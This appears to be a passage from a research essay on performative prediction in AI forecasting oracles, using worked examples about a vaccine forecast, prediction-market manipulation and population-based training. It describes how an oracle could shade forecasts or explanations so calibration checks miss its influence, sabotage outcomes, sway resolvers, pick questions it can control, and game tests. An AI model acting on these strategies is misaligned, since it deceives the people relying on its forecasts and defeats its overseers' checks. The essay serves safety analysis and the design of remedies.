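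But the ministry uses these forecasts to decide, which creates a new way to game the score. Suppose one vaccine programme has a 50% chance of success and another has 25%, and the ministry funds the one with the higher forecast. If the oracle reports both chances honestly, the ministry funds the first programme and the expected loss is 0.25. If the oracle reports 20% for the first and 25% for the second, the ministry funds the second and the expected loss is about 0.19. The false forecast is not penalised, because the first programme never runs and nobody finds out whether it would have succeeded.

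Boeken and colleagues take the numbers in this example from earlier work on decision rules. They also prove that ordinary scores can't guarantee correct forecasts in general, even when the chance of the outcome given each decision doesn't depend on the forecast. In some cases the best-scoring forecast is wrong even for the decision people actually take. A developer who knows how the ministry decides can do better, for instance by rewarding the oracle for how well the decision turns out for the ministry. The oracle then has a reason to recommend the better programme, but it is now trying to bring about good outcomes, the kind of goal oracle designs were supposed to avoid.

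### Training towards a fixed point

The training method also affects whether a model learns to exploit its influence. Oesterheld and colleagues discuss methods that treat the probability of the event as fixed while adjusting the forecast, so a forecast is never rewarded for making the event more predictable. After each announcement, the developer estimates how likely the event turned out to be and moves the next forecast towards that number. In the example with *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.4, a forecast that starts at 0.5 moves to 0.4, then 0.36, then 0.344, and so on towards the fixed point.

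FutureWorld's comparison of four answers against the same outcome works partly in this way, though only while influential answers are rare among the four.

Training towards a fixed point would be slow on the vaccine question. Each step requires a wait of a little over five years, so the three steps from 0.5 to 0.344 would take more than fifteen years, and the reaction function would almost certainly change in that time. The method also doesn't account for whether the correct answer it reaches is good for the people who act on it.

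### Influence through a number and through text

Chan, Oesterheld and colleagues, and Boeken and colleagues all model the forecast as a set of probabilities. A language model can also explain its reasoning, and readers may respond more to the explanation than to the probabilities. The following figures are invented for illustration.

Suppose that only the number matters and that its effect is small, with *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.01. Moving the announced number from 0 to 1 would then raise the chance of the event by only one percentage point. The fixed point is 0.3030 and the best report is 0.3010. Reporting 0.3010 instead of the fixed point lowers the expected loss by about 0.000004 per question.

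Such a small advantage would be hard to detect in training. For a forecast of 0.3, the loss is 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.18. The average loss over *n* questions has a standard error of 0.18/√*n*, so the developer would have to score about 2 billion questions before the standard error was as small as the advantage.

Now suppose that the oracle can also choose what to include in its explanation, and that one version lowers the chance of the event from 0.30 to 0.29. The oracle announces 0.29, which is correct. The expected loss falls from 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.2100 to 0.29 × 0.71 = 0.2059, a gain of about 0.004. The standard error is that small after some 2,000 questions. (A convincing comparison between two sets of answers would need roughly eight times as many questions in each set, and the same multiple applies to the shaded number.)

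The gain from text is about a thousand times larger because the oracle can use text to move the event while still reporting the correct probability. The gain is then roughly proportional to the size of the movement. When the number is the only means of influence, the oracle has to misstate it to move the event, and the penalty for error cancels much of the benefit. The gain is therefore roughly proportional to *b*², so a tenth of the influence gives roughly a hundredth of the gain.

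This also makes the influence harder to detect. Events that the oracle rates at 29% happen 29% of the time, so a calibration check would not reveal the influence. Each statement in the explanation could also be true, because choosing which considerations to mention may be enough to influence the outcome. The developer could publish only the number, but readers would have no reasoning to check and might reasonably trust the forecast less.

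The bound of *b*/2 is therefore a limited safeguard, because it restricts how false the number can be but not how far the rest of the answer can make the world more predictable. Rubi and Johannes consider the extreme case and argue that, since life is fairly chaotic, the most predictable worlds may be ones in which everyone is dead or controlled by a hostile superintelligence. An oracle would need enormous influence to bring that about, and these models give no estimate of how likely it is. Still, making the world more predictable keeps reducing the oracle's expected Brier loss until the outcome is completely certain.

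### The incentive as a diagram

Developers rarely know the reaction function that the algebra requires, but they can draw a causal influence diagram knowing only what affects what. The diagram has a node for each decision, uncertain quantity and reward, and arrows for causal effects. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, draw one for a question-answering system. The answer depends on the question, and the reward depends on the question, the answer and the state of the world. The diagram also has an arrow from the answer to the state of the world, because people read the answer.

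To find what the system could gain by controlling, they look for paths that lead to the reward. An arrow runs from the state of the world to the reward, so the system could gain by controlling the world. The arrow from the answer to the world gives it a way to do so. In their example, a respected system predicts that a company will go bankrupt within a week. Investors then lose confidence, the company fails, and the system earns its reward for a correct answer.

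An eclipse question has only one of the two arrows. The reward depends on the eclipse, so the oracle would in principle gain by controlling it, but no answer can affect it. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) introduces a narrower concept, the instrumental control incentive, for cases where a path runs from the system's decision through some quantity to its reward. The vaccine question has such a path, unlike the eclipse question.

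The second arrow, from the answer to the outcome, can appear without any change to the training program or the loss. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) models ordinary supervised learning without this arrow, because the correct labels don't depend on the system's answers. But if a system predicts share prices and people trade on its predictions before the label is known, the arrow is present.

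Proposed remedies limit how an answer can affect the outcome it is scored on. The counterfactual oracle is rewarded only for answers that nobody reads, so a rewarded answer cannot influence the outcome through its readers. The low-bandwidth oracle's answers are still read, but it can choose from only a few permitted answers.

The diagrams show where an incentive is possible but not how strong it is. The diagram is the same for *b* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.4, although the gain from distorting the number is thousands of times larger in the second example. The method also treats the system as an agent that pursues its training reward and understands its situation. It therefore describes an incentive that a trained model may or may not be motivated to act on.

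### What happens during the delay

The arrow from answer to world stands for a chain of events. The ministry reads the vaccine forecast in 2026 and sets a budget in 2027. A laboratory that loses its funding cancels a trial in 2028, and its researchers move to other work. Other funders may see the same forecast, or see that the ministry has pulled out. All of this happens before the reward arrives in January 2032.

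Extra years can matter a great deal because the gain from distorting the number rises faster than the influence. Suppose, again for illustration, that each annual budget adds 0.08 to *b* and that the fixed point stays at 0.33. With one budget, the best report is 0.32 and the gain is about 0.0002. With five budgets, *b* is 0.4, the best report is 0 and the gain is 0.022, which is about a hundred times larger even though influence has grown only fivefold.

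Real influence may not build up so steadily. By 2029 the ministry may have a newer forecast and ignore the old one, or a scientific breakthrough may matter more than anything the ministry read in 2026. Answers to some short-horizon questions can also strongly affect the outcome, since a bank run can happen within a day. The delay matters mainly because it affects how many of the decisions that settle the outcome come after people read the answer.

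Boeken and colleagues cite a Covid forecasting project that used this fact to limit its own influence. It kept to horizons short enough that new public health measures would barely affect the numbers it predicted. This approach doesn't work for the vaccine question, because most of the decisions that will settle it haven't been made yet.

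## Acting on the event, or on whoever decides how the question resolved

The reaction function describes how a forecast influences the event through its readers, as when the health ministry sees a forecast of 0.1, believes it and moves its money. A forecaster that can act for itself doesn't need anyone to believe its forecast. It can act on the event directly, or tamper with the record that the developer will later look up.

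### Making a forecast come true

*The Case for Scientist AI*, by the AI safety organisation LawZero, gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and also wants to predict the result. The player could predict accurately by forecasting that Brazil will lose and then throwing the game.

Suppose a player forecasts whether his own team, Brazil, will win. Brazil has a 60% chance if he plays his best and a 5% chance if he plays as badly as he can. An honest forecast of 0.6 has an expected Brier loss of 0.24. If he forecasts 0.05 and throws the game, his expected loss is about 0.05, and the forecast is perfectly calibrated. He would gain much less by forecasting a win, because he can't raise the chance above 60%. Many people who work on difficult projects are in the same position, since they can make the project fail more reliably than they can make it succeed. A forecaster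 that acts on events will therefore often do best by forecasting failure and then causing it.

The oracle would be in the footballer's position if a vaccine laboratory also used it to analyse trial data. After announcing a 0.1 chance of a vaccine, it could analyse the data carelessly and lower its expected loss by 0.008 for each percentage point this took off the actual chance.

Training reinforces the careless analysis only if the analysis and the forecast share a reward, as they would if one long-running agent did both jobs and got a single reward at the end.

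A more ordinary version is an agent that predicts how long its own work will take. *Predicting Your Own Effort* (Bacon, Chen and colleagues, 2012) studies a manager who predicts when a task will finish and a worker who can slow down. In one example, the manager loses points for the squared error of the prediction, while the worker's score is twice the predicted time minus the actual time. Given any prediction, the worker does best by finishing quickly. But if the manager predicts a late finish and the worker slows down to match it, the manager gets a perfect score and the worker's score also rises. A coding agent that estimates how long a job will take and then does the job is both manager and worker.

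Some real outcomes are even easier to control. Users of the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket bet about $84,000 on which words would come up in an earnings call that the crypto exchange Coinbase held on 30 October 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025) reports that the chief executive, Brian Armstrong, closed the call with a list: "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3." He told listeners that he had been following the market, and DL News quotes a bettor thanking him for the "gift".

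In DeFi Rate's *Coinbase CEO Says Earnings-Call Stunt Was ‘Fun’ After Triggering Prediction Markets*, the CEO says he acted spontaneously after a colleague shared a link to the market. He doesn't indicate that he had money on the result, so this is weak evidence about what people do for a payout. It is better evidence that influencing an outcome can take little effort, since one sentence settled bets on two platforms.

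### Scores that don't reward harm

Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, looked for scores that avoid this problem. They worried that a prediction market on whether a terrorist attack will happen could reward terrorism, and that a company's internal market on a product launch could reward sabotage. In their model, as Boutilier (2011) summarises it in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, experts report a forecast, can then act to change the probabilities, and care only about what the mechanism pays them. The principal, who pays them, cares about the outcome. Shi and colleagues call a mechanism principal-aligned if it gives nobody an incentive to take actions the principal considers undesirable, and they characterise all the proper scoring rules with this property.

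The Brier loss shows what such a rule has to do. Assume that the principal wants the event to happen and that the forecaster has already reported *p*. The forecaster's stake in the event is the reward if it happens minus the reward if it doesn't, which is

−(1 − *p*)² + *p*² = 2*p* − 1.

The stake is negative for every report below one half. After a report of 0.1 it is −0.8, so the forecaster gains if the vaccine fails. Adding a bonus of 1 whenever the event happens keeps the score proper and changes the stake to 2*p*. This is never negative, so the forecaster never gains from sabotage.

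Bacon and colleagues find the scores that do the same for completion times, and note that their theorem could also come from a generalised version of the result by Shi and colleagues. For example, take a task that can't last longer than 30 days. The manager has predicted day 20, but the worker could finish on day 12. If both lose the squared error, finishing on day 12 costs each of them 64 points and waiting until day 20 costs nothing. One of the scores that satisfies their conditions is

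−60*x* + 2*xm* − *m*²,

where *m* is the predicted day and *x* the actual day. Finishing on day 12 now scores −640 and waiting until day 20 scores −800. The manager still does best by predicting the expected finishing day, so the rule rewards accuracy without rewarding delay.

A principal-aligned mechanism may have to pay forecasters more than a mechanism without this protection. Shi and colleagues call this overpayment and find that, in the worst case, it grows in proportion to the number of forecasters. They find a similar cost when the mechanism's designer is uncertain what the principal wants or when the forecasters can take only certain actions.

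Preventing sabotage might cost more as the number of forecasters grows. Some ordinary markets pay each forecaster only for improving on the previous forecast, so the total payment doesn't grow as more people join. But anyone who lowers the forecast gains if the event doesn't happen, and any one of them might be able to sabotage it. Each therefore needs a separate bonus to offset that gain, and all the bonuses must be paid if the event happens.

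For an AI developer, overpayment hardly matters, because the reward is a number in a training program and the developer can increase it without spending more money. The other limits are more serious. The developer has to decide for every question which outcome is better, and on a question about an election it shouldn't try to encourage either result. It also can't set the stake to zero for every report, because the reward would then be the same whether or not the event happened, so it couldn't depend on accuracy.

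The bonus also creates a strong incentive in the other direction. After a report of 0.9, the oracle's stake in a vaccine is 1.8. If readers react to the forecast, the bonus can distort the forecast, as it did in the ministry example. In training like FutureWorld's, the bonus would cancel out because every answer to a question receives it.

The model also assumes that forecasters care only about the payment, an assumption Boutilier drops. In one of his examples, a mayor will rent a banquet hall for a ceremony if rain is likely, and the weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. Boutilier's remedy is a payment that offsets the forecaster's private benefit, so that the two together work like a proper score. To set it, the mayor needs to know how much the forecaster gains from each decision. If she has only a rough idea, she can limit the incentive to lie but generally can't remove it.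 A developer that doesn't know its model's goals has even less information for setting such a payment.

### The record and the resolver

Training scores a forecast against the declared result, not against the event itself. Someone records what happened, the resolver reads the record and declares a result, and a program computes the reward from that result. If *p* is the forecast probability and *d* is the declared result, the Brier loss is (*p* − *d*)², so the true outcome affects the loss only by affecting *d*.

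In a causal influence diagram, arrows connect these steps in a chain that ends at the reward. Under Everitt and colleagues' criterion, a system could gain from controlling any step in the chain. They mention a demonstration that the right sequence of moves in Super Mario makes the game run arbitrary code. In principle, a system could use such a flaw to raise its reward without completing the game.

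The bonus for a good outcome does not protect against this, because it rewards the declaration too. An oracle that had forecast 0.9 would gain as much from the approval of a useless vaccine as from the approval of a good one.

Traders seem to have exploited a weakness of this kind in 2026. On 12 February, Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price is higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) found that after the launch, large orders began arriving on Binance, the biggest crypto exchange, in the last ten seconds of each window. Net order flow in those seconds rose by about 50%. The rise was sharpest when the bet was nearly even, and in those windows about a quarter of the price movement reversed within ten seconds. Real news about Bitcoin would have moved the price for longer, so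 the traders were probably trying to change the price only at the end of the window, when it determined the payout.

Dai and colleagues classed the 10% of windows with the most unusual late trading as manipulated. In normal windows, a side that the market gave a 90% to 100% chance just before the close lost 1% of the time. In manipulated windows, such a side lost 34% of the time when the late trades pushed against it. Of roughly 243,000 accounts, 821 together made $8.2 million in the manipulated windows over two months and broke even in the rest.

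The study identifies these 821 accounts by their profits and has no direct evidence of what their owners intended. Some might have been hedging, buying or selling Bitcoin to limit their losses on the contract. Dai and colleagues reject this as the main explanation, partly because the late trades overturned bets that were almost decided, when there was very little left to hedge.

A fall in profits after a rule change supports their interpretation. In August, Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price, and from 14 August it used the average over the final 60 seconds. A push in the last ten seconds moves that average only a sixth as much. The same method identifies 921 accounts that together made $7.4 million in manipulated windows during the 79 days before the change, and $8,000 in an equally long period afterwards.

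A longer horizon also helped. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract used the same settlement rule, but late order flow rose by only about 7%, with no detectable effect on the price. A push of limited size just before settlement decides fewer bets when the price has had more time to move away from its starting point. This doesn't show that long delays are safe, because an oracle with five years to act could start much earlier.

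People can also get the result they want from a resolver without touching the event or its measurement. Polymarket's resolver is UMA, a system that crypto developers call an "oracle". *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes the procedure. Someone proposes a result and puts down a deposit, and the result stands if nobody objects within a period of two hours to two days. People dispute about 1.5% of proposals. Holders of UMA's tokens then settle each dispute by a vote that takes 48 to 96 hours, and voters who choose the wrong result pay a penalty.

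The penalty, which is meant to encourage honest votes, falls on anyone who votes differently from the majority. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, points out that voters gain by agreeing with the majority and may be afraid to vote for the truth when a large holder backs another outcome. At the time of the survey, the five largest accounts controlled 45.6% of the votes, and the thirteen largest controlled more than 65%, enough to pass a result.

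In March 2025, Polymarket had a market worth about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the Trump administration before April. It resolved to "yes" although nobody had confirmed a deal. Polymarket admitted that the result was unexpected and had come too soon, but denied that this was a market failure that called for refunds (Malwa, 2025, CoinDesk).

Reports of the vote differ. ForkLog repeats a claim from a post on X that one holder cast 5 million tokens through three accounts, a quarter of all votes. *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker* names an account with about 1.3 million tokens and adds that nobody seems to have made much money. The case shows that a declared result can differ from what happened, but it doesn't show that someone arranged the result for profit.

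A vote on the vaccine question could be just as contentious. Many viruses cause colds, so in January 2032 someone might have to decide whether a vaccine against a few of them counts. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* suggests using language models to interpret such rules and leaving the most ambiguous cases to people. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) considers a similar role for them in Polymarket's disputes. Using a language model would be cheaper than a vote, but the model might read articles and reports that the oracle had written in the meantime. If it were a later version of the oracle, it might also interpret "vaccine" in the same way.

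A developer could avoid relying on a resolver by scoring the forecast against a market price, but traders can move prices with false evidence. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) describes a suspicious 2017 poll that put the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan. On the prediction market PredictIt, the price of a contract on her re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 and ended the day at 70. An expert quoted in the paper thought the pollsters mainly wanted attention, with profit secondary.

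The oracle's advice can also determine which result the developer is able to measure. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) proposes scoring a recommendation against an outside outcome, whether or not anyone follows the recommendation. This does not work if the ministry always follows the oracle and observes only the result of the programme it chose.

### From traders to trained models

The trading cases are good evidence that a badly designed settlement rule can attract manipulation within weeks, but they are weaker evidence about how a model would come to manipulate anything. Sempere and Lawsen note that forecasting platforms don't train human forecasters from scratch, and that the forecasters are "merely repurposed or incentivized". A trader already wants money and can read the settlement rules before placing a bet. Training can reinforce manipulation in a model only after the model has tried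 it, either by chance or because it worked out that manipulation would score well. If rewards take five years to arrive, the model would have few opportunities to try it by chance.

A model could be worse than human users in other ways. Only about one account in 300 fits the pattern of a Bitcoin manipulator, and most users never learned the tactic. But a developer may run thousands of copies of one model, so a tactic that training reinforces would be available to all of them.

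People also lose interest in distant rewards. Sempere and Lawsen quote a forecaster on whether the US government would sue Apple, Amazon or Facebook. He said a lawsuit would earn him points soon, but the question would probably take five years to resolve negatively, and by then he wouldn't care about his score. Updating a model's weights in 2032 doesn't require the forecaster to have stayed interested in the score.

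AI agents sometimes interfere with their own scoring. For example, coding agents have tampered with the tests that check their work. This is still quite different from a forecasting model acting to make its forecast true.

Neither FutureWorld nor Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* shows a forecasting model making its forecast true by carrying out the predicted event or interfering with a resolver. FutureWorld's models had almost no means of affecting the outcomes. Hudson's toy predictors came closer, since they learned to manipulate a decision-maker, but they did it through their forecasts.

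In a direct test, researchers could ask a model to forecast whether a piece of software will pass its tests by Friday, then give it part of the programming work. They would reward one group of models for accurate forecasts and give another group the same reward whatever they forecast. If only the first group did worse work after forecasting failure, that would be evidence that rewarding accuracy had affected the work.

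## Preferring questions whose outcomes can be swayed

Suppose an oracle can choose between two questions. One asks whether a fair coin will land heads. No announcement affects the coin, so the best report is 0.5 and the expected Brier loss is 0.25. The other asks whether a little-traded share will rise by Friday, and most of the people who trade it follow the oracle. If the oracle announces a probability *p*, the share's chance of rising is given by the linear reaction function *f*(*p*) = 0.05 + 0.9*p*. Announcing 0 gives the share a 5% chance of rising, and announcing 1 gives it a 95% chance. The expected loss is 0.05 in both cases.

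An oracle that ignored its influence would report the fixed point, 0.5, and lose 0.25 on the share, the same as on the coin. An oracle that uses its influence loses only a fifth as much on the share. If the reward depends on which question the oracle answers, training can teach it to pick the share, even though the share is no easier to forecast honestly.

An accuracy score favours easy questions in general, and an eclipse is even easier to predict than the share. But a developer can filter out eclipse questions, for instance by dropping every question on which human forecasters are already nearly certain. That filter would keep the share question, because it looks like a coin toss to anyone who doesn't know what the oracle will announce. Among the remaining questions, the oracle does best on those where it knows more than humans do and those where it can determine the outcome itself.

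### Where the choice comes in

A developer might save labour by letting the model write its own training questions or pick them from a list, but the model could then favour questions whose outcomes it can sway. It could do the same by rewording users' questions. If a user asks whether there will be a vaccine by 2031, the model could suggest asking whether the ministry's own programme will produce one, which depends much more on what the ministry reads.

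Sempere and Lawsen prove that a forecaster who wants a low average Brier loss should skip some questions even when it knows the exact probability. If its average loss is *p*(1 − *p*), with *p* below one half, it should answer only when the chance of the event is below *p* or above 1 − *p*. With an average of 0.16, that means skipping everything between 20% and 80%, and any report between 0.4 and 0.6 would worsen the average whatever happened. The coin falls in the range to skip, and so does the share unless the oracle announces 0 or 1, in which case answering improves its average.

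An oracle can't benefit from declining to answer in FutureWorld, because a missing probability gets the worst possible score. A developer who wants an oracle to admit ignorance has to set a smaller penalty for declining. If that penalty is 0.10, an oracle that can't influence the outcome scores best by declining whenever the event's probability is between about 11% and 89%. An oracle that can influence the outcome would still answer the share question.

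The training schedule can also introduce this preference, without the model choosing anything. Spending more training time on questions where the score is improving is reasonable, because a model can't learn to predict something like a coin toss. But the loss on the share question can fall from 0.25 to 0.05 as the model learns to announce extreme forecasts, so the schedule would include more questions like it. The loss would fall in the same way if the model were getting better at analysing the company.

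### Questions that drop out of training

Han and colleagues couldn't resolve about a third of their questions on time and discarded those. Discarding questions wastes data but does little other harm if a question's chance of being discarded is unrelated to its outcome.

It does more harm if one outcome is likelier to be scored than the other. Let *q* be the chance of the event, *s*₁ the chance that the developer scores the question if the event happens, and *s*₀ the chance that the developer scores it if the event doesn't. Even for an oracle with no influence at all, the best report is then

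*qs*₁ / (*qs*₁ + (1 − *q*)*s*₀).

This equals *q* only if *s*₁ and *s*₀ are the same (or *q* is 0 or 1). Suppose the developer trains in January 2029 on the questions that have resolved by then. The vaccine question can resolve that early only if regulators approve a vaccine, so *s*₀ is zero and the best report is 1. A model trained this way would learn to predict that everything people ask about will happen.

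Forecasting platforms have made a milder version of this mistake. Sempere and Lawsen found that on Good Judgment Open and similar sites, an early forecast counts for the whole score if the question resolves after two weeks, but for only 2/52 of it if the question runs for a year. If an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks and otherwise won't happen, the formula, with *s*₁ = 1 and *s*₀ = 2/52, gives 74% as the best forecast to report. Sempere and Lawsen point to a question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, where the crowd's early forecasts seemed too high in this way. One question is weak evidence, and they don't think the forecasters were doing it consciously.

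Discounting late scores has the same effect, because the discount takes the place of *s*₁ and *s*₀. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) gives the example of a series that Bob can lose early but can't win early. If later scores count for less, a forecaster does best by overstating the chance that Bob loses. When a question can resolve early either way, such as whether a company will choose a particular candidate as chief executive, the direction of the distortion isn't obvious.

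A developer can avoid this bias by holding every question until its scheduled date, even if it resolves early. But an oracle might still influence whether a question resolves at all. Rubi and Johannes note that an oracle scored only on resolved predictions has an incentive to affect "whether and how" they resolve. An oracle that gives a vaccine a 0.1 chance of approval receives a penalty of 0.81 if the vaccine is approved, but no penalty if the question was worded so loosely that the developer discards it. An oracle that could get every losing question discarded could forecast 0 each time and never be penalized.

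In training like FutureWorld's, a discarded question produces no update, so training doesn't directly reinforce whatever caused the developer to discard it. But the bad forecast isn't penalised, and similar forecasts still earn reward whenever they turn out right. The developer could instead assign a fixed loss to unresolved questions. A loss of 0.25 would still be much smaller than 0.81, and a loss of 1 would penalise the oracle for every event that somebody else postponed. In GRPO, either loss would cancel out, because all four answers to the question would receive it.

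Forecasts about decisions raise the same problem, because nobody can score a forecast about a programme that the ministry didn't fund. The oracle that understated one programme's chances so that the ministry would fund the other in effect chose which of its forecasts would be scored. Boeken and colleagues prove that a proper score can depend on the forecasts for rejected options only through their effect on which option people chose, so it can never guarantee that those forecasts are correct.

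### When the choice earns no reward

Two features of FutureWorld remove the reward for preferring one question to another. Fixed rules and templates generate the questions from websites, so the model doesn't pick them. GRPO also compares each answer only with other answers to the same question, so an answer about the share gets no credit for scoring better than an answer about the coin.

Suppose the model writes a question and answers it in the same attempt, and GRPO compares four such attempts. Three are about coins and have an expected loss of 0.25 each, while the fourth is about the share and has an expected loss of 0.05. The average is 0.20, so the share attempt's loss is 0.15 below average, and training makes attempts like it more common. The influential answer gets full credit even while it is rare, because each attempt has its own question and outcome.

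Taking away the choice of question doesn't remove the incentive to influence the outcome of an assigned one.

### An experiment with selection among whole models

Other parts of the training process may give credit for making later questions easier even where the ordinary updates do not. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change in a system's inputs caused by the system's own behaviour. For example, a news recommender that must predict clicks can improve its accuracy by predicting better or by driving away the users whose clicks are hard to predict. They call an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as though it weren't there, and revealed if the learner would learn to act on it given enough capacity and training.

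They built two very simple tests, so that task difficulty couldn't explain a learner's failure to act on the incentive. In the prediction test, the learner guesses two random numbers, each zero on average, and its loss is the squared error. The best guess for the current round is zero for both. But if the learner guesses more than 0.5 for one number, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected loss now and makes one of the next round's numbers perfectly predictable.

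The other test is the one that resembles Carlsmith's game of taking 1 point or giving 10 to the next day's agent. It is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| Previous move | Cooperate now | Defect now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | ½ |
| Defected | −1 | −½ |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, but cooperating adds a full point to the next one. The training gives no weight to later rewards, so an agent that learns what its designers intended will defect.

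With ordinary training, learners passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and every few steps replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Although the loss and the rewards stayed the same, many learners gave up reward in the current round to get more in the next, especially in large populations (up to 1,000 learners) with short intervals between replacements.

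Part of the explanation is that selection depends on results over a longer period than a single update does. To check this, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer layer of reinforcement learning that maximised the reward summed over one or more steps. Agents again learned to cooperate, but only when the sum covered more than one step.

Population-based training produced cooperation even when selection happened after every step, so a longer period between selections can't fully explain it. Selection can favor cooperation without any agent planning ahead, because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round and so tends to have a good score. In a population of cooperators, an agent that switches to defecting earns an extra half point once, but its defection lowers its own score in the next round and it falls behind the others.

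The same correlation explains the Q-learning result that Carlsmith discusses. When the experimenters gave Q-learning a particular starting state and one invented memory of a bad result from defecting, it mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs. Without that preparation, it always learned to defect.

They tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. If a learner makes the next round easier, the benefit goes to the learner that arrives next, so selection does little to favour that behaviour. Context swapping brought the results of both tests close to those of ordinary training, and none of the 30 Q-learning runs was mostly cooperative. The exception was the smallest population, with 10 learners and selection after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

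Context swapping did not work in a more realistic simulation of a news recommender, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users came back more often if the recommended article interested them, and each recommendation increased their interest in its topic. Population-based training raised accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests more and narrowed the user base sooner. Within a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. The simulation builds in some of this shift, so it happens under any training. When Krueger and colleagues compared learners at the same accuracy, they found that population-based training added to the shift only above 60% accuracy, and that there was less shift than usual at low accuracy. Swapping made no significant difference to the shift. Krueger and colleagues suggest that swapping doesn't suit this setting, because the copies become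 different from each other and a recommender that is good for one audience may be bad for another.

The learners were tiny and the environments were simulated, and none of the learners made forecasts that people read. The experiment is good evidence that selection can bring out an incentive that ordinary updates leave hidden, but it doesn't show how strong the effect would be in a language model. Still, the recommender resembles a forecaster that improves its score by changing which questions it gets. Each arriving user is in effect a question about what they will click, and by the end almost all the questions came from one type of user.

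### Choosing a forecaster by its record

A developer with several forecasting models will keep the one with the best record on resolved questions, and customers choose among companies' forecasters in much the same way. Suppose two models are equally good, and 5% of the questions each receives are like the share question. One model reports 0.5 on those, and the other announces 0 or 1. The second model's average loss is lower by 5% of 0.20, or 0.01, more than half of superforecasters' lead over the best AI models on ForecastBench in late 2025.

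If each model has answered its own thousand questions, luck would typically produce a difference of about 0.008 between their average scores (assuming a standard deviation of 0.18 per question, as for a forecast of 0.3). The developer would therefore usually pick the influential model. Picking one of a few models each year is also much weaker selection than replacing a fifth of a population every few steps. The risk grows if the developer repeats the choice many times and trains each new generation from the last winner.

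The questions in the record also have to be comparable. In 2029, the resolved questions among those due by the end of 2031 are mostly ones where the event has already happened, so the record favours models that gave high probabilities to everything. A developer who compares models that answered different questions may pick the one that got the easiest set.

Giving every model the same questions removes that advantage and weakens the incentive to make the world more predictable in general. If events with a 30% chance became events with a 10% chance, the lowest possible expected loss would fall from 0.21 to 0.09 for every competitor. A rival that answers after seeing the oracle announce 0 on the share may even gain more, because it can report 0.05 and have an expected loss of 0.0475, slightly below the oracle's 0.05. A general increase in predictability improves a model's relative standing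 only when its competitors answered different questions or answered at a different time, as when a developer compares this year's model with last year's.

Context swapping would only partly work here. A developer could assign new questions to models at random, so that a model that makes future questions easier mostly helps its competitors. This wouldn't help with the share question, because the announcement and the outcome it affects belong to the same forecast. A stricter rule is to ignore results from deployment altogether, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) forbids choosing among saved models by their error after deployment.

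### Assigned questions, baselines and screening

Assigning questions from outside is the easiest remedy, and FutureWorld shows that a program can do it at scale. It works less well for an oracle with real users, because people choose their next questions partly based on earlier answers. The developer can still train the oracle only on questions from a separate source.

Another approach is to score each answer against a baseline for the same question, such as the average loss of human forecasters. This removes the preference for easy questions but not the preference for questions the oracle can sway. The oracle and the baseline do equally well on the coin and the eclipse, so neither question gives the oracle an advantage. But if human forecasters put the share at 0.5 before the oracle's announcement, their loss is 0.25 and the oracle's is 0.05, so the oracle beats the baseline by 0.20.

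The way margins over a baseline are combined also matters. Sempere and Lawsen show that a forecaster who wants a high average margin over the crowd should still skip questions where the margin will be small. If the crowd says 5% and the forecaster knows the event won't happen, reporting 0 beats the crowd by only 0.0025, while good forecasters tend to have average margins above 0.05. Summing the margins instead removes this reason to skip, but it rewards copying. If half of the crowd says 0.2 and half says 0.6, a forecaster who reports the average, 0.4, beats the crowd's average loss by 0.04 whatever happens, without knowing anything about the question.

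Screening deals with influence more directly, by removing questions whose outcome an answer could move too far. FutureWorld's filters don't check for this. A separate benchmark by Han and colleagues includes a question about which of 22 words and phrases, including "Banana", Google will say on its next earnings call. Coinbase's chief executive settled bets on that kind of question by saying one sentence. The missing check in FutureWorld does no harm while the answers stay unpublished, and the developer could easily add a filter for influence if it started publishing them.

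The filter might not need to be very precise. On a question with a fixed point of 0.5 and a linear reaction function, announcing 0 or 1 beats an honest report only if the slope *b* is above one half. With a fixed point of 0.33 and a *b* of 0.1, the oracle gains only about 0.0003 from the best false report. Rough estimates of *b* could therefore catch the questions where the oracle gains most by misstating the number, but they would miss many questions where its explanation has more effect than its number. The developer shouldn't use the oracle itself as the filter, because an oracle that benefits from questions whose outcomes it can influence has an incentive to let them through.

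The main drawback is that people often ask for forecasts to decide what to do, and those questions are the most likely to fail the screen. The health ministry's vaccine question would fail it. The developer could still let the oracle answer, but leave the result out of its training and its record. The oracle would then get no feedback on the forecasts that the ministry relies on most.

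## Training only on what has already happened

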